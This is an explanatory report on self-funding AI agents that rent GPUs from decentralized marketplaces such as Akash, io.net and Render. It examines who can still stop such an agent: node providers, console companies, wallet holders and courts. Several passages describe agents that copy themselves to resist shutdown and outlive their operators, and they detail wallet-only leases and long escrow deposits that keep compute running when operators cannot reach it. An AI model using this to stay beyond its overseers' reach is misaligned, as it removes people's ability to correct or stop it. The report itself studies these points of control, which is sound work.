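# Decentralized GPU marketplaces and self-funding AI agents: who can still cut off the compute?

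## What is a self-funding agent, and why does it depend on rented computers?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over many steps. The model might search the web, run code or send a message, then read the result and choose the next action. Every step costs money, because the program occupies a computer and the model needs a lot of computing to produce each answer. Normally these bills are paid by the operator, the person or organisation that deploys the agent and that others could ask to stop it. A self-funding agent pays its own running costs from a wallet it controls and income it earns.

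On the funding site Manifund, a person working from Poland describes giving an agent a server, a wallet with 21.5 USDC (a digital token meant to be worth one US dollar) and the job of paying for itself, and estimates that the server costs about $10 a day. The crypto publication Bankless reports that in the Conway Automaton, an open-source agent template, the program's loop stops when the wallet balance reaches zero.

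An ordinary agent stops running when its operator stops paying for it. A self-funding agent covers its own bills, so it may keep running after its operator has lost interest or disappeared, and anyone who wants it to stop has to find another way.

### From self-funding to self-sovereign

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe where this could lead. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. Such an agent has four properties:

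- Operational independence: it performs tasks without a person overseeing it in real time.
- Resource autonomy: it obtains and spends enough money or computing credit to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence: it can move or copy itself between computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it changes its methods and tools as conditions change.

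The paper arranges these properties into four levels. At level 1, a sponsor supplies the accounts, computers and means of payment, and can end the agent by stopping its process or revoking its credentials. At level 2, the agent holds and spends its own funds, and its expected income at least covers its costs. Level 3 agents can also start copies of themselves on new machines, and they become hard to remove once new copies appear faster than people shut down old ones. Level 4 agents can also reliably revise their own code and strategies.

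A self-funding agent sits at level 2, and the paper gives the condition for reaching it as an inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq M + T + S + F + W$$

The left side is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, such as a week. The right side is its costs over the same period: running the model (M), using outside tools and services (T), renting servers and storage (S), paying transaction fees (F), and the waste from failed attempts (W). An agent at this level still runs on a particular host, or through an account tied to somebody's identity, and whoever shuts that host down disables the agent, however much money is in its wallet. Qu and colleagues call this the choke point. They expect self-sovereign agents in the near term but accept that no full example existed when they wrote in April 2026.

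### What the wallet does and does not change

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many independent computers keep in agreement, with no single company in charge. A wallet is software for holding and spending money on that record. Each payment is signed with a private key, a long secret number, and any person or program that has the key can spend the money. Agents mostly hold stablecoins, which are crypto tokens meant to keep the value of a currency, such as USDC for the US dollar.

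Banks and card networks are poorly suited to programs. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) points out that banks ask for government-issued identification, and card networks ask businesses for legal registration and tax numbers. A program has none of these, but it can generate a key pair by itself in an instant. Card processors also charge a minimum of around 30 cents a payment, which rules out the purchases of a fraction of a cent that an agent may make all day. With x402, a newer protocol designed for such purchases, a web service answers a request with a bill, and the software pays it and sends the request again.

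Others may still be able to control an agent's wallet. Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, announced wallets in August 2026 that give agents a stablecoin balance and spending controls. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026), customers could only claim a name at the time of the announcement, and the controls limit single payments but not a series of them. Qu and colleagues describe arrangements in which an agent and its copies share one wallet with the developer, who can withdraw the funds they need to keep running. The researchers think developers will prefer such profit-sharing arrangements at first, since a fully independent wallet earns the developer nothing.

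*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists among common misconceptions the idea that a wallet lets an agent survive on its own. The survey separates two senses of autonomy that are often confused. The first is acting on one's own perception and learning, which many agents now do. The second is resisting tampering and shutdown, which holding money does not help an agent do. A wallet lets a program pay without a person approving each payment, something that conventional payment systems can also offer. Even if nobody else can touch the wallet, an administrator can still switch off the server. Several of the survey's contributors work for blockchain companies, so hostility to the technology does not explain their caution.

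### Three things an agent may buy

An agent is software, so it needs a processor, memory and electricity, all of which are in a physical place and belong to someone. An operator who runs an agent on a machine at home pays for the electricity and can turn the machine off. *OpenClaw Hardware Requirements*, a guide by the vendor Valletta Software, lists a Mac mini and a home server among the options for OpenClaw, a popular agent program. An agent that buys its own computing has to buy it from someone, and it may buy any of three quite different things.

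The cheapest is a small server for the control loop, the ordinary program that gives the model its instructions and the latest results, receives the model's choice of action and executes it. OpenClaw publishes instructions for running an agent on a server from Hetzner, a German hosting company. The user rents a small Linux server, installs Docker, and starts the agent inside a container, which packages a program with the files it needs and isolates it from the rest of the machine. The agent's settings and saved logins stay in a folder on the server, so they survive a restart, but they are lost if the host deletes the server and no copy exists elsewhere. OpenClaw puts the price of running around the clock at about $5, presumably a month. DigitalOcean, another hosting company, recommends 4 GB of memory and two processors for personal use, which a cheap laptop can match.

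That set-up does not require a GPU, the kind of chip that performs very many calculations at once and on which large language models usually run. According to Valletta Software, a GPU matters only to someone who runs the model on their own hardware. An agent can run an open-weight model itself, because the developer has released the trained parameters for anyone to download, but it then needs a GPU server. Both conventional cloud companies and decentralized GPU marketplaces, such as Akash, io.net and Render, rent these out. In a decentralized marketplace, many independent owners offer machines, and a blockchain records the matching or the payment. The owner or manager of such a machine is called the node provider.

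These marketplaces are one type of what the industry calls decentralized physical infrastructure networks, or DePIN. *A Survey of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Network, Research Directions, and Open Challenges* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how participants in these networks earn tokens by installing and running equipment such as wireless hotspots, storage or processors, while users pay tokens according to what they use. Xu proposes letting agents join as customers. Node providers would list their GPUs and prices on a blockchain, agents would bid from their own wallets, and smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) would allocate the machines and release the money. This is a proposed design, so it doesn't show how any existing network treats customers who are not people.

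The usual argument for such a marketplace is price. Allen and colleagues report that a GPU there can cost much less than at a comparable cloud company, but they find no systematic benchmarks showing when a whole job is cheaper. Small jobs, such as getting answers from an existing model, probably are. Training a very large model may not be, because the machines exchange data over the public internet. A self-funding agent mostly needs answers from a model, so it would probably pay less on a marketplace.

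The agent can also buy model answers one at a time instead of using its own GPU. It sends text to a company's server, which returns the model's reply, and the company charges for each request. Vultr, a hosting company that sells this service, tells customers to switch it on in their account, copy a key into the agent's settings, and check which models are available because the selection can change. A seller can therefore cut the agent off by cancelling the key or withdrawing the model it relies on. Some sellers accept cryptocurrency, including OpenRouter, which Qu and colleagues mention, but they can still refuse requests from an agent that pays anonymously.

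An agent on a $5 server that buys its answers thus depends on two suppliers, and a refusal from either halts it until it finds another. On a rented GPU machine, the control loop and the model can run side by side, so the agent no longer needs the company selling answers. GPU marketplaces matter for control because they can reduce the agent's suppliers to one, which may be a stranger renting out a spare machine.

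### A test for the accountable counterparty

A point of leverage is any party or rule able to deny, interrupt or end an agent's use of compute. Leverage is easiest to use where the rental includes an accountable counterparty, meaning a party that others can identify, that has agreed to terms, that can stop the service in practice, and that a court or regulator can reach. A party can easily meet some of these conditions but not others. For example, a node provider whom nobody can find may still be able to switch off a machine, and a well-known company may have lent its name to a network without controlling any of the computers on it.

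An ordinary cloud account is a good baseline. The test applies separately to the seller and the tenant (whoever rents the machine).

| Condition | Seller (the cloud company) | Tenant (the account holder) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable | A named company | A name and usually a payment card |
| Bound by terms | Its contract with the customer | The terms accepted on opening the account |
| Able to stop the service | Suspends the account or switches off the server | Shuts the server down or stops paying |
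| Reachable by law | Registered and doing business in known countries | Usually, if the details are true |

The seller's column is the more reliable of the two. A customer can lie about a name or use a stolen card, and a know-your-customer check, in which the seller verifies the customer's identity, catches only some of this. The cloud company can still suspend the account. Qu and colleagues count account suspension, throttled access and policy changes among the main risks that deployed agents face today, and they expect these risks to push developers towards agents that depend less on any one platform.

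The authorities have nobody to approach about a GPU rental only when both the tenant and the machine's owner are out of reach. If the network knows the tenant only as a wallet address but the machine is in a registered company's data centre, the company can end the rental, and a court can order it to. If a well-known firm rents a GPU from an anonymous owner abroad, the authorities can go to the firm.

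Xu notes that nobody can sue an agent or compel it to testify, and courts look for the people behind it. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a product liability suit brought against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. Qu and colleagues cite the case to show where liability now falls. When an agent with a wallet rents a computer, the useful question is whether anyone can trace the agent to an operator who can still stop it.

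### The claim that nobody need consent

*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) makes the strongest case that computers can already be rented without a company as the seller or a person as the buyer. The paper is a work of speculative design about AI agents that carry out the wills of the dead, but this part of it describes the present. It says that decentralized networks now provide computation that anyone can buy "without an account, a company, or a jurisdiction consenting", and that the buyer can even be a smart contract. It cites Venice.ai, which sells answers from open-weight models for cryptocurrency and requires no account, and Phala, which rents out machines with trusted execution environments, hardware that keeps a running program's memory hidden from the machine's owner. It also cites an experiment called Spore.fun, in which agents on such machines held their own wallets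 and paid for their own model answers, and no human could step in and stop them.

That sentence makes three claims, and the examples support only one of them. A sale without an account shows that the tenant can stay unidentified. There can still be a company on the other side, such as Venice.ai, and it can refuse to sell. Whether a jurisdiction has to consent depends on where the machines are and who owns them, which can't be determined from the method of payment.

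Hu and Fangting's *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) is also speculative design, built around a fictional technical standard dated 2035. They argue that on the infrastructure they describe, responsibility "smears" across model providers, makers of secure hardware, compute networks and token holders, none of whom can see inside the protected hardware or stop the agent. In their design, an agent goes bankrupt rather than dying. It freezes when its wallet can no longer pay and resumes when anyone adds funds.

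Someone who can't see inside a program may still be able to stop it, just as a landlord without a key to a locked room can still cut the electricity to the building. The paper's comparison with smart contracts also has limits. A smart contract is hard to halt because thousands of computers hold a copy of it, and Hu and Fangting recall that stopping one in 2016 took a disputed change to the entire Ethereum network. A language model needs far too many computing resources to run that way. It runs on particular machines under a lease, an agreement by which one node provider runs one tenant's software at a set price, and the owner of a machine can turn it off.

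Both papers allow for more control than their boldest claims suggest. Hu and Fangting expect control to shift to the outside services an agent uses, since stablecoin issuers can freeze funds and other services can refuse to deal with it. Hu and Long describe the infrastructure as "unstoppable in practice while contingent in principle", since it lasts only as long as developers and node operators keep it going. They add that no one in particular can turn it off. That may be true of a blockchain, but it is harder to argue for a rented GPU, which a specific provider controls.

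## How does renting a machine on Akash work, and who is the other party?

Akash runs on its own blockchain and publishes documentation for every step of a rental, so outsiders can check who controls what. Its home page, *The Open Cloud for AI's Next Frontier*, carries the slogan "Global Grid. No Off Switch." The text under the slogan describes a network that keeps working when some machines fail, but Akash's technical pages list three ways an individual rental can end.

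Akash sets prices by reverse auction. The tenant names the most it will pay, and node providers compete by offering to charge less.

### One rental from start to finish

The tenant first writes a deployment file. According to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, the file lists the containers to run, the processors, memory, storage and GPUs they need, and the highest price the tenant will pay. It can also specify the machine's location. At this point, only the tenant has the file.

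Next the tenant signs a transaction that posts the request to the blockchain and puts a deposit into escrow. The request becomes an order, which stays open for about five minutes. Anyone can now look up the tenant's wallet address, requested resources and maximum price.

It is less clear whether the public can also see which software the tenant plans to run. Akash Network lists the containers among the data the blockchain stores. An older page, Akash Network's *How does the Marketplace work?*, describes a transaction that contains only the deposit, the groups of resources and a hash of the manifest. The manifest is the detailed set of instructions that the node provider receives later. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash, but anyone who has the file can check that the two match. A node provider who kept the manifest could therefore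 show an investigator that it was the one the tenant had committed to.

Node providers run software that watches for orders and bids on those it can fill, usually within two minutes. Each bid shows the node provider's wallet address, its price and attributes it has published about itself, such as the region, data centre and hardware. An auditor may confirm some of these attributes, but anyone on the network can act as an auditor by sending a transaction. An investigator could use a data centre named in a bid as a lead, but would still need to check it.

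The tenant picks a bid and signs another transaction, which creates the lease. The public record links the tenant's address, the node provider's address and the agreed price. The documented fields don't include either party's name or rules about what the tenant may do with the machine.

The tenant then sends the manifest directly to the node provider over an encrypted connection, and the blockchain keeps no copy. Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* lists the full specification of each service, the network ports, the environment variables and any credentials for downloading private software as the manifest's contents. Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and developers often put passwords and API keys in them. So the node provider may learn far more about an agent than the public can, including which outside services the agent uses.

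The containers typically start within a minute. The node provider gives the tenant web addresses for them under its own domain, so anyone using the agent's service at such an address can see who hosts it.

From then on, the escrow account pays the node provider for every block, a batch of transactions that the blockchain adds about every six seconds. The tenant can change the software or its settings during the lease, but must close the lease and start again to change the machine's size or switch node providers.

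The tenant can end the lease with a closing transaction. The lease also ends when the deposit reaches zero. The containers then stop immediately, and the tenant needs a new deployment to restart. The node provider can also close the lease, though Akash Network describes this as rare. Whichever party closes the lease, the tenant gets the unspent deposit back.

No step in this sequence requires a person. Software that has the wallet's private key can sign each transaction, and the same documentation suggests automatically accepting the lowest bid to save money. Node providers' bids are also automatic. A lease can therefore begin without anyone on either side reviewing it, and the machine's owner may not know that an agent is running there.

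Tracing the payments may not identify the operator either. Several depositors can now fund one deployment, and Akash Network lists "automated agent funding mechanisms" as one of the uses. A sponsor can pay for a machine without controlling what runs on it, so an investigator who traces the deposit may find someone who can withhold further money but cannot close the lease.

### AKT, ACT and the circuit breaker

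Akash tenants could previously pay in USDC. *What Burn-Mint Equilibrium Means for Akash* (Javed, 2026) explains that these payments helped the network grow but weakened demand for AKT, its tradable token. Since an upgrade on 23 March 2026, tenants have funded their deposits with ACT, a credit worth about one dollar of computing. Nobody can sell ACT or send it to another wallet.

A tenant gets ACT by burning AKT. Akash Network's *Burn Mint Equilibrium On Akash*, the specification of the system, describes burning as moving the tokens into a vault, where they are out of circulation. If the tenant burns $B$ AKT at a price of $P_{\text{mint}}$ dollars, it receives $A$ ACT:

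$$A = B \times P_{\text{mint}}$$

When the node provider has earned that credit, the system destroys the ACT and pays out $S$ AKT at the price on that day:

$$S = \frac{A}{P_{\text{settle}}}$$

Suppose AKT costs $1.14 and a tenant wants $1,000 of computing. The tenant burns about 877 AKT and receives 1,000 ACT. If AKT rises to $1.50 before payment, the node provider receives about 667 AKT, and about 210 AKT stay out of circulation. If AKT falls to $0.90, the node provider receives about 1,111 AKT, and the system must create about 234 more than were burned. The payment is worth $1,000 in both cases, and the holders of AKT carry the risk.

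Under this arrangement, an agent with savings in a stablecoin has to take the extra step of acquiring AKT before it can fund a lease from its own wallet. No new party has to approve the tenant. Under the specification, minting ACT requires a valid account, a reliable price and enough AKT. One address can supply the AKT while another receives the ACT, so a sponsor can still pay for an agent even though ACT is not transferable. A tenant can convert leftover ACT back to AKT at the current price.

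The system can, however, pause minting for everyone. Its circuit breaker depends on the collateral ratio, which compares the value of the AKT in the vault with the credits that tenants have not yet spent:

$$CR = \frac{\text{AKT in vault} \times \text{AKT price}}{\text{outstanding ACT}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the vault can cover every credit. The system issues a warning below 0.95 and stops minting ACT below 0.90. While minting is paused, payments to node providers continue, and tenants can top up existing deposits with AKT directly. An agent that already has a lease and some AKT could therefore keep running.

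Before the launch, Akash ran a two-week public test with 52 scenarios and $10,000 in rewards. Javed reports one bug, which made the system stop minting in the range where it should only have issued a warning. The developers fixed it, and later tests of the circuit breaker passed.

Daodu (2026) reports in *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain* that AKT lost 12.1% in the week to 3 November 2026. If tenants had bought all outstanding ACT at the start of that week, and the vault had held no reserve, the ratio would have fallen to about 0.88 and minting would have stopped. But the vault contains AKT burned at many prices, and the design includes a starting reserve, so the fall alone does not show that the breaker tripped.

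The circuit breaker is a poor way to target a particular agent because it responds to the price of a token, affects every new buyer of ACT, and doesn't stop machines that are already running.

### What an H100 costs, and how long the deposit lasts

Akash's home page advertises an H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU widely used for AI, for $1.33 an hour, compared with $3.93 on Amazon's cloud. Bids on Akash are in uact per block, where one uact is a millionth of an ACT. At 600 blocks an hour and $1 per ACT, $1.33 an hour is about 2,217 uact per block.

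| Period | Blocks | Cost in ACT (about the same in dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 600 | 1.33 |
| One day | 14,400 | 31.92 |
| 30 days | 432,000 | 957.60 |

A day costs about three times the $10 that the person on Manifund estimated for their agent's server. At the $0.61 per AKT that Daodu gives for early November, a wallet would have to burn roughly 1,570 AKT to pay for 30 days.

At 1.33 ACT an hour, the minimum deposit of about 5 ACT lasts about 3 hours 45 minutes. An agent that only ever deposited the minimum would have to add money more than six times a day. For services meant to run indefinitely, Akash Network recommends depositing enough for 30 to 90 days, or about 958 to 2,873 ACT for this machine.

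Freezing an agent's wallet may not stop its lease right away, because the node provider draws on money already in escrow. A lease with a 90-day deposit could continue for months after the agent lost access to the rest of its money. The deposit and the price per block are on the blockchain, so an investigator can calculate when the lease will end if nobody adds funds.

Such a calculation should start from the formula, because some of Akash's worked examples are wrong. In a table of sample bids, Akash Network lists a machine at 8,500 uact per block as costing $9.18 a month. The formula on the same page gives 3,672 ACT, which is 400 times as much. Elsewhere, Akash Network gives the cost of 5,000 blocks at 8,500 uact per block as 4.25 ACT, but the correct figure is 42.5 ACT. At that price, a 5 ACT deposit would run out in 59 minutes, not the more than eight hours given in the example.

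The advertised price also doesn't guarantee that a machine is available, so an agent with plenty of money may still find nothing to rent. In *Akash Network*, a review for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Nishball and Patel report that they could not rent an H100 or the newer H200, and that they waited hours for bids on cheaper GPUs. Demand has since grown on at least part of the network. Akash Network's *PIP Spot and Reservation Revenue Share Proposal* (2026) reports that average use of a group of community-funded GPUs rose from 59% in February 2026 to 72% in May, and it describes the market as short of supply.

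### A wallet or an account

A tenant can go through these steps with its own wallet or with an account on the Akash Console website. The Console used to serve wallet users too, but Beauchamp announced in *Introducing Console Air* that they would lose access to their deployments there on 18 May 2026. They could move to Console Air, open-source software that they run themselves, or use command-line tools.

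On the wallet route, the tenant holds the private key and signs every transaction. Nobody opens an account for the tenant. The node provider and the public know the tenant only by its wallet address, unless the manifest or the agent's behaviour reveals more.

On the Console route, a customer signs in with an email address or a social media account. Akash Network's *How Funding Works* lists free trial credits, card payments and coupon codes as the ways to fund the account. The trial does not require a card, so a new customer may have provided little information about themselves. An earlier guide, Akash Network's *Using Console with Your Wallet*, gives a 24-hour limit for trial deployments.

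The customer can then create an API key in the account's settings and give it to a program. According to Akash Network's *Akash Console Integration*, the Console identifies the customer by this key, signs the transactions, sends them to the blockchain and pays the deposits from the customer's credit. Akash Network shows a complete deployment in five requests, with no crypto and no person involved after the set-up.

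The Console now also keeps each lease funded by drawing on the account balance automatically. According to an earlier guide, Akash Network's *Deployment Lifecycle*, the customer had to choose a deposit of at least $5 and add money later to prevent closure. With automatic funding, an operator who forgets about an agent may leave it running until the credit is gone.

### The company behind the Console

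The Console's owner is almost certainly Overclock Labs, a company that develops and maintains much of Akash. In *Overclock Labs Joins Forces with Cloudmos to Advance the Akash Supercloud*, Horn announced that the company had bought Cloudmos, which made a tool for deploying software on the network. Overclock Labs' *Terms of Service* (2026) for Homenode, a sister product on the same web domain, are a contract between the user and Overclock Labs Inc. They incorporate the Akash Network Terms of Service, which are on the Console's site, and require individual arbitration of disputes. In the revenue proposal, the company's fees cover card processing, conversion of dollars into AKT and the price risk on managed deployments, which are costs of a service like the Console.

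Overclock Labs can cut off a Console customer because the customer does not hold the wallet's private keys. Akash Network's *Console API* describes wallets that the Console manages, so users have no keys to look after. Whoever runs the Console can disable an API key, refuse to sign a new deployment, stop paying into escrow or send the transaction that closes a lease. The service's design makes this possible even without a suspension clause in the terms. The terms do affect whether a customer who is cut off has a claim against the company.

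The company has no such power over a lease signed by someone else's wallet. When Beauchamp announced the end of wallet access on the Console, he told users that the change would not affect their existing leases, node providers or deposits. Both ways of renting use the same blockchain and the same node providers, so someone whose Console account is suspended can still rent with their own wallet.

Even so, Overclock Labs may be on the seller's side of some wallet leases. The revenue proposal concerns GPUs funded by a community programme. The company collects the income from these GPUs and passes most of it to a pool that token holders control by vote. Under the proposal, the company would keep 10% of income from ordinary leases and 30% from reserved capacity. The GPUs earned about $4,950 a day in May 2026. An agent that rents one from its own wallet has no account with Overclock Labs, but its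 payments reach an identifiable company.

The network's upkeep also depends on this company. Overclock Labs' *Q2 2026 AEP Support Services Proposal* requests $620,342 from the community pool for three months of work, including support for node providers and maintenance of the core software. A court could order the company to stop that work, but that alone would not end any lease.

The four conditions for an accountable counterparty give different results on the two routes:

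| Condition | Tenant with its own wallet | Node provider | Console customer | Overclock Labs, as the Console's owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable | Only a wallet address | A wallet address, a web domain and a self-declared location | An email or social login, often a card | A named company |
| Bound by terms | The lease's price and payment rules | The lease's price and payment rules | The Console's terms | The Console's terms |
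| Able to stop the service | Yes, with the private key | Yes | Yes, through the account | Yes, for leases the Console signs |
| Reachable by law | Only if someone links the address to a person | Depends on who and where it is | Usually, if the account details are true | Yes, as an incorporated company |

With the Console, authorities therefore have a company to approach and possibly a customer to trace. With the wallet route, the node provider is the only party besides the agent that can certainly stop the machine. If only the agent has the private key, its operator cannot sign the closing transaction, even if investigators find the operator, who agrees to help.

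### The planned move to Solana

Akash intends to leave its own blockchain. In October 2025, The Block reported that Akash's founder, Greg Osuri, considered Solana, a much larger blockchain, a "strong contender" to replace it. A year later, Akash Network confirmed the choice in *Akash Announces Migration to Solana* (2026), on the day AKT holders finished voting on Proposal 346. Daodu reports that 97.3% supported the proposal, on a turnout of 69.4%.

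AKT holders approved only a Solana version of the token and a one-way route, open for two years, for moving their existing tokens to it one for one. That is less than the announcement's title suggests. Moving the marketplace itself requires another proposal and has no date. The plan first calls for a test of at least six weeks with at least 25 node providers, then a 14-day rehearsal. Even if the test had begun on the day of the vote, it could not have finished by early December 2026, so leases still run on Akash's own blockchain.

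The token is further along. Daodu expected it to launch two to three weeks after the vote, provided two independent audits were complete. The Akash blog now lists a November recap titled *AKT on Solana, and an easier first deploy*, which suggests that the launch went ahead.

Solana's technical guide *Migrate a Cosmos app chain* explains how to bridge a token to Solana. Akash's blockchain locks a holder's AKT, and a program on Solana issues the same amount after checking proof of the deposit. Akash's blockchain has to keep running for as long as the bridge exists.

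If the marketplace also moves to Solana, a tenant will still rent from a node provider who physically controls the machine, and the Console can still sign for its customers. But different people or companies may be able to change the marketplace's rules. Akash's blockchain currently relies on about 100 validators, who operate the computers that keep its record in agreement, and they have to coordinate for a major software upgrade. On Solana, a program's upgrade authority (whoever holds the key for changing its code) can alter the program without consulting validators. If Overclock Labs or a small committee held that key for the marketplace, a court would have a clearer target than it has now.

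Leases might also end differently. Akash's blockchain can run recurring tasks automatically with every block, including payments from escrow. According to the guide, Solana doesn't run tasks this way, so software outside the blockchain has to send an instruction each time. On Solana, Akash would need someone to operate that software, or another way to make sure a lease closes when its deposit runs out.

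## Can an agent rent from io.net, Render and similar networks without a person?

On Akash, a program with its own wallet can rent a machine without opening an account. io.net and the Render Network also advertise to agents, but their documentation describes customer accounts, which a company or foundation can close. A person normally has to open the account first, which the advertising doesn't mention. After that, an agent can choose a machine, start it and shut it down by itself.

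### io.net's Agent Cloud

io.net advertises more than 10,000 GPUs, although critics have disputed its counts. On 25 March 2026 the company launched Agent Cloud, which it presented as a way past logins, KYC checks and approval workflows, since all of these need a person at a keyboard. The Green Sheet's *New io.net platform allows AI agents to purchase their own computing power* (2026) reproduces the press release, which calls the product Agent Compute and promises GPUs "without human intervention". The claim soon spread. BlockEden.xyz's *io.net Agent Cloud* (2026), a post on a blockchain company's blog, repeats as fact that agents can rent GPUs and pay for them without a KYC form or a login.

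In *Agent Cloud*, the product's documentation, io.net tells customers to log in and copy a personal API key from their dashboard into the agent's settings. The agent sends this key to an io.net server, which refuses the request if the key is missing or invalid. The server offers 18 tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets agents find and use outside tools. The agent can use them to look up hardware, estimate prices, and start, extend or end a rental, but none of them opens an account or issues a key.

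The text of the press release promises less than its headline does. It criticises big cloud companies for demanding lengthy onboarding and minimum commitments, and Gaurav Sharma, io.net's chief executive, talks about start-ups and solo developers who lose weeks to procurement. The release adds that developers can set spending limits, though *Agent Cloud* gives no instructions for doing so. The agent it describes works for a developer who has an account, and replaces the people who would have compared prices and configured servers. Sharma calls the launch a step towards autonomous agents and accepts that today's agents depend on humans for infrastructure.

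### What the x402 top-up automates

An io.net account holds IO Credits, each worth one dollar. If an agent tries to start or extend a rental and the balance is too low, the server returns a bill in the x402 format with the amount, token, blockchain and payment address. Payment is currently in USDC on Solana. The agent's wallet sends the full amount in a single transfer, io.net adds the credits to the account, and the agent repeats its original request.

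The bill is slightly larger than the missing amount. If $S$ is the shortfall and $F$ is the payment provider's fee, the agent pays $Q$ dollars:

$$Q = \max(1,\; S + F)$$

Suppose a rental costs $20, the account holds $16.40 and the fee is 22 cents. The shortfall is $3.60, so the agent pays 3.82 USDC, which appears on the bill as 3,820,000 because amounts are listed in millionths of a USDC. If the shortfall were only 40 cents, the agent would still pay the one-dollar minimum, and the rest would stay in the account as credit. If the agent sends too little, io.net holds the payment and adds no credits until the remainder arrives.

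io.net uses x402 to refill existing accounts, so a person doesn't have to visit the dashboard when the money runs low. A service could also use x402 to sell to anyone who pays, without requiring an account. On io.net, though, an agent that has money but no API key doesn't receive a payment request.

An agent's payment to io.net may also pass through a payment company. According to io.net's *IO Credits*, customers who buy credits on the website pay through Spherepay if they use USDC and through Stripe if they use a card. The x402 bill also includes a provider's fee, but *Agent Cloud* doesn't name the provider. A card payment for a specific rental still goes through the account, because io.net converts it into credits and then spends them, according to *Card Payment FAQs*.

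All of these routes end with a balance in io.net's own records, whereas Akash uses escrow on its blockchain. Freezing an agent's wallet would not affect its IO Credits, and only io.net could stop the agent from spending them.

Withdrawing purchased credits from io.net requires a person, because the customer has to apply to its finance team, which usually takes three to seven business days. If a rental ends early, the unused money is returned as credits, and purchased credits expire after 12 months. An agent that kept its savings on io.net could therefore lose access to them if it lost its account. An account that runs short may get a small overdraft, such as $10, and five minutes to pay before a deployment fails.

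### What io.net knows and what it can stop

io.net's *Create Account* lists logins through Google, Apple, GitHub, Hugging Face, X and Worldcoin, or a one-time code sent by email. The documented steps don't include an identity document, so the launch claim about KYC is fair for sign-up, but the claim about logins is wrong.

An email code shows that a person or program can read an inbox. Worldcoin is the only sign-in option designed to show that an account belongs to a unique human, and customers can choose another. The account may still give investigators a lead, because Google or GitHub may know more about its user than io.net does, and a card payment leaves a record with Stripe.

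The seller is much easier to identify. The *Privacy Policy* on io.net's website, dated September 2023, lists io.net, inc. at an address on Broadway in New York. It allows the company to collect names, postal addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and to disclose personal information without notice where the law requires it. The policy is two and a half years older than Agent Cloud, so details may have changed, but it points to an incorporated company that an American court can reach.

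io.net has the technical means to cut off a customer, whatever grounds for suspension its terms of service give. It runs the service that checks logins, the billing system and the software that manages rented machines, all of which appear in the architecture pages of its *Overview*. According to the same documentation, when a customer connects to a cluster, the customer and the rented machine each open a connection to an io.net server, which passes the traffic between them. The customer's connection depends on that server even though the documentation advertises a mesh network with no single point of failure, because the mesh only links the rented machines to one another.

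Cancelling an API key would stop an agent from starting or extending rentals. Software already running might continue until the paid hours ran out, unless io.net or the machine's owner also shut it down. io.net should be able to tell roughly where the software is running, since every rental request must specify either one location or a private pool of machines.

The operator may also be able to stop the agent. Anyone with access to the io.net account can list its rentals and end them, so an operator with the login can shut down the agent's machines even if only the agent holds the wallet's private key. The same operator could not shut them down on Akash's wallet route. An operator without the login would need io.net's help to end the rentals.

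Businesses can also build one application that serves many io.net customers and sends each customer's requests with that customer's key. io.net could then block the account behind a particular agent without shutting down the whole application.

### Rendering and general computing on Render

OTOY, a graphics software company, founded the Render Network in 2017 so that 3D artists could render their work on other people's idle GPUs. The customer submits a 3D scene and gets finished images back. According to Render Network's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the network mainly supports the rendering programs OctaneRender, Blender Cycles and Redshift. An agent could buy images from Render, but it couldn't use a rendering job to run its control loop or a language model.

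To run its own software, an agent needs general computing, where the customer supplies a container with almost any software inside. Render offers this through Dispersed, which opened in December 2025. Dispersed is a subnet, or separate service, within the Render Network and pays node providers in the same RENDER token.

Dispersed's *From Render Farms to AI Compute* (2026) describes Bitmap, an art project by Muhammet Altun that turns one block of Bitcoin transactions into an animated sculpture every day. A small program on Cloudflare's servers sends the daily request, a container on Dispersed calculates the sculpture's geometry, and the Render Network renders the frames. The work used to take 35 hours on Altun's own workstation and now takes 15 minutes. Dispersed says Bitmap has run every day since 1 January 2026 without anyone stepping in.

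In the reported case of Bitmap, software rented GPUs for months without a person approving each rental. However, a named artist set it up, and it followed a fixed schedule, with no language model deciding what to buy. The case shows that a rental can run unattended, but not whether an agent could have become a customer on its own.

Dispersed is also designed for short jobs. According to Dispersed's *Secure, On-Demand Compute for AI Jobs*, the customer sends a signed request, a node runs the container and exports the results, and the resources shut down as soon as the job finishes. Because there is no permanent server, an agent that used Dispersed for its model would probably run its control loop somewhere else, as Altun does with his scheduling program. Closing the agent's Dispersed account would then take away the model but leave the loop running.

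### Who accepts Render's customers

Most rendering customers deal with OTOY, which handed stewardship of the network to the Render Network Foundation in 2023 but still runs the largest service, at rendernetwork.com. Render Network describes receiving income in both ordinary money and RENDER tokens. The network takes a 5% fee on completed jobs, uses the remaining ordinary money to buy RENDER, and destroys those tokens along with any that customers paid directly. An agent with a wallet might be able to pay in tokens, but OTOY could still refuse to serve it through the website.

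Dispersed has stricter rules on paper. Its user terms, which took effect on 21 May 2026, name the Render Network Foundation, a Cayman Islands entity, as the network's legal representative (Dispersed, 2026). Every user must be at least 18 and provide their full legal name, email address, nationality and home address. The Foundation may ask for government identification and may suspend anyone who doesn't provide it.

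Unless the network agrees otherwise, users pay by credit card, debit card, gift card or a similar method, and must keep a valid payment method on file. The terms don't list stablecoins. A program has no age, nationality or home, so under these rules it can rent only through the account of a person or an organisation.

A day later, the company published Dispersed's *On-Demand GPU Infra for AI Agents* (2026), which quotes a claim from a conference presentation that an agent "becomes a buyer of compute". In the presentation, a company called Manifest Network showed Agent1, an AI assistant that splits each question into three GPU jobs. The first converts the question into numbers that capture its meaning, the second gathers earlier conversations and tools, and the third writes the answer. A cheap gaming GPU can handle the first job, but the third may need a much faster one.

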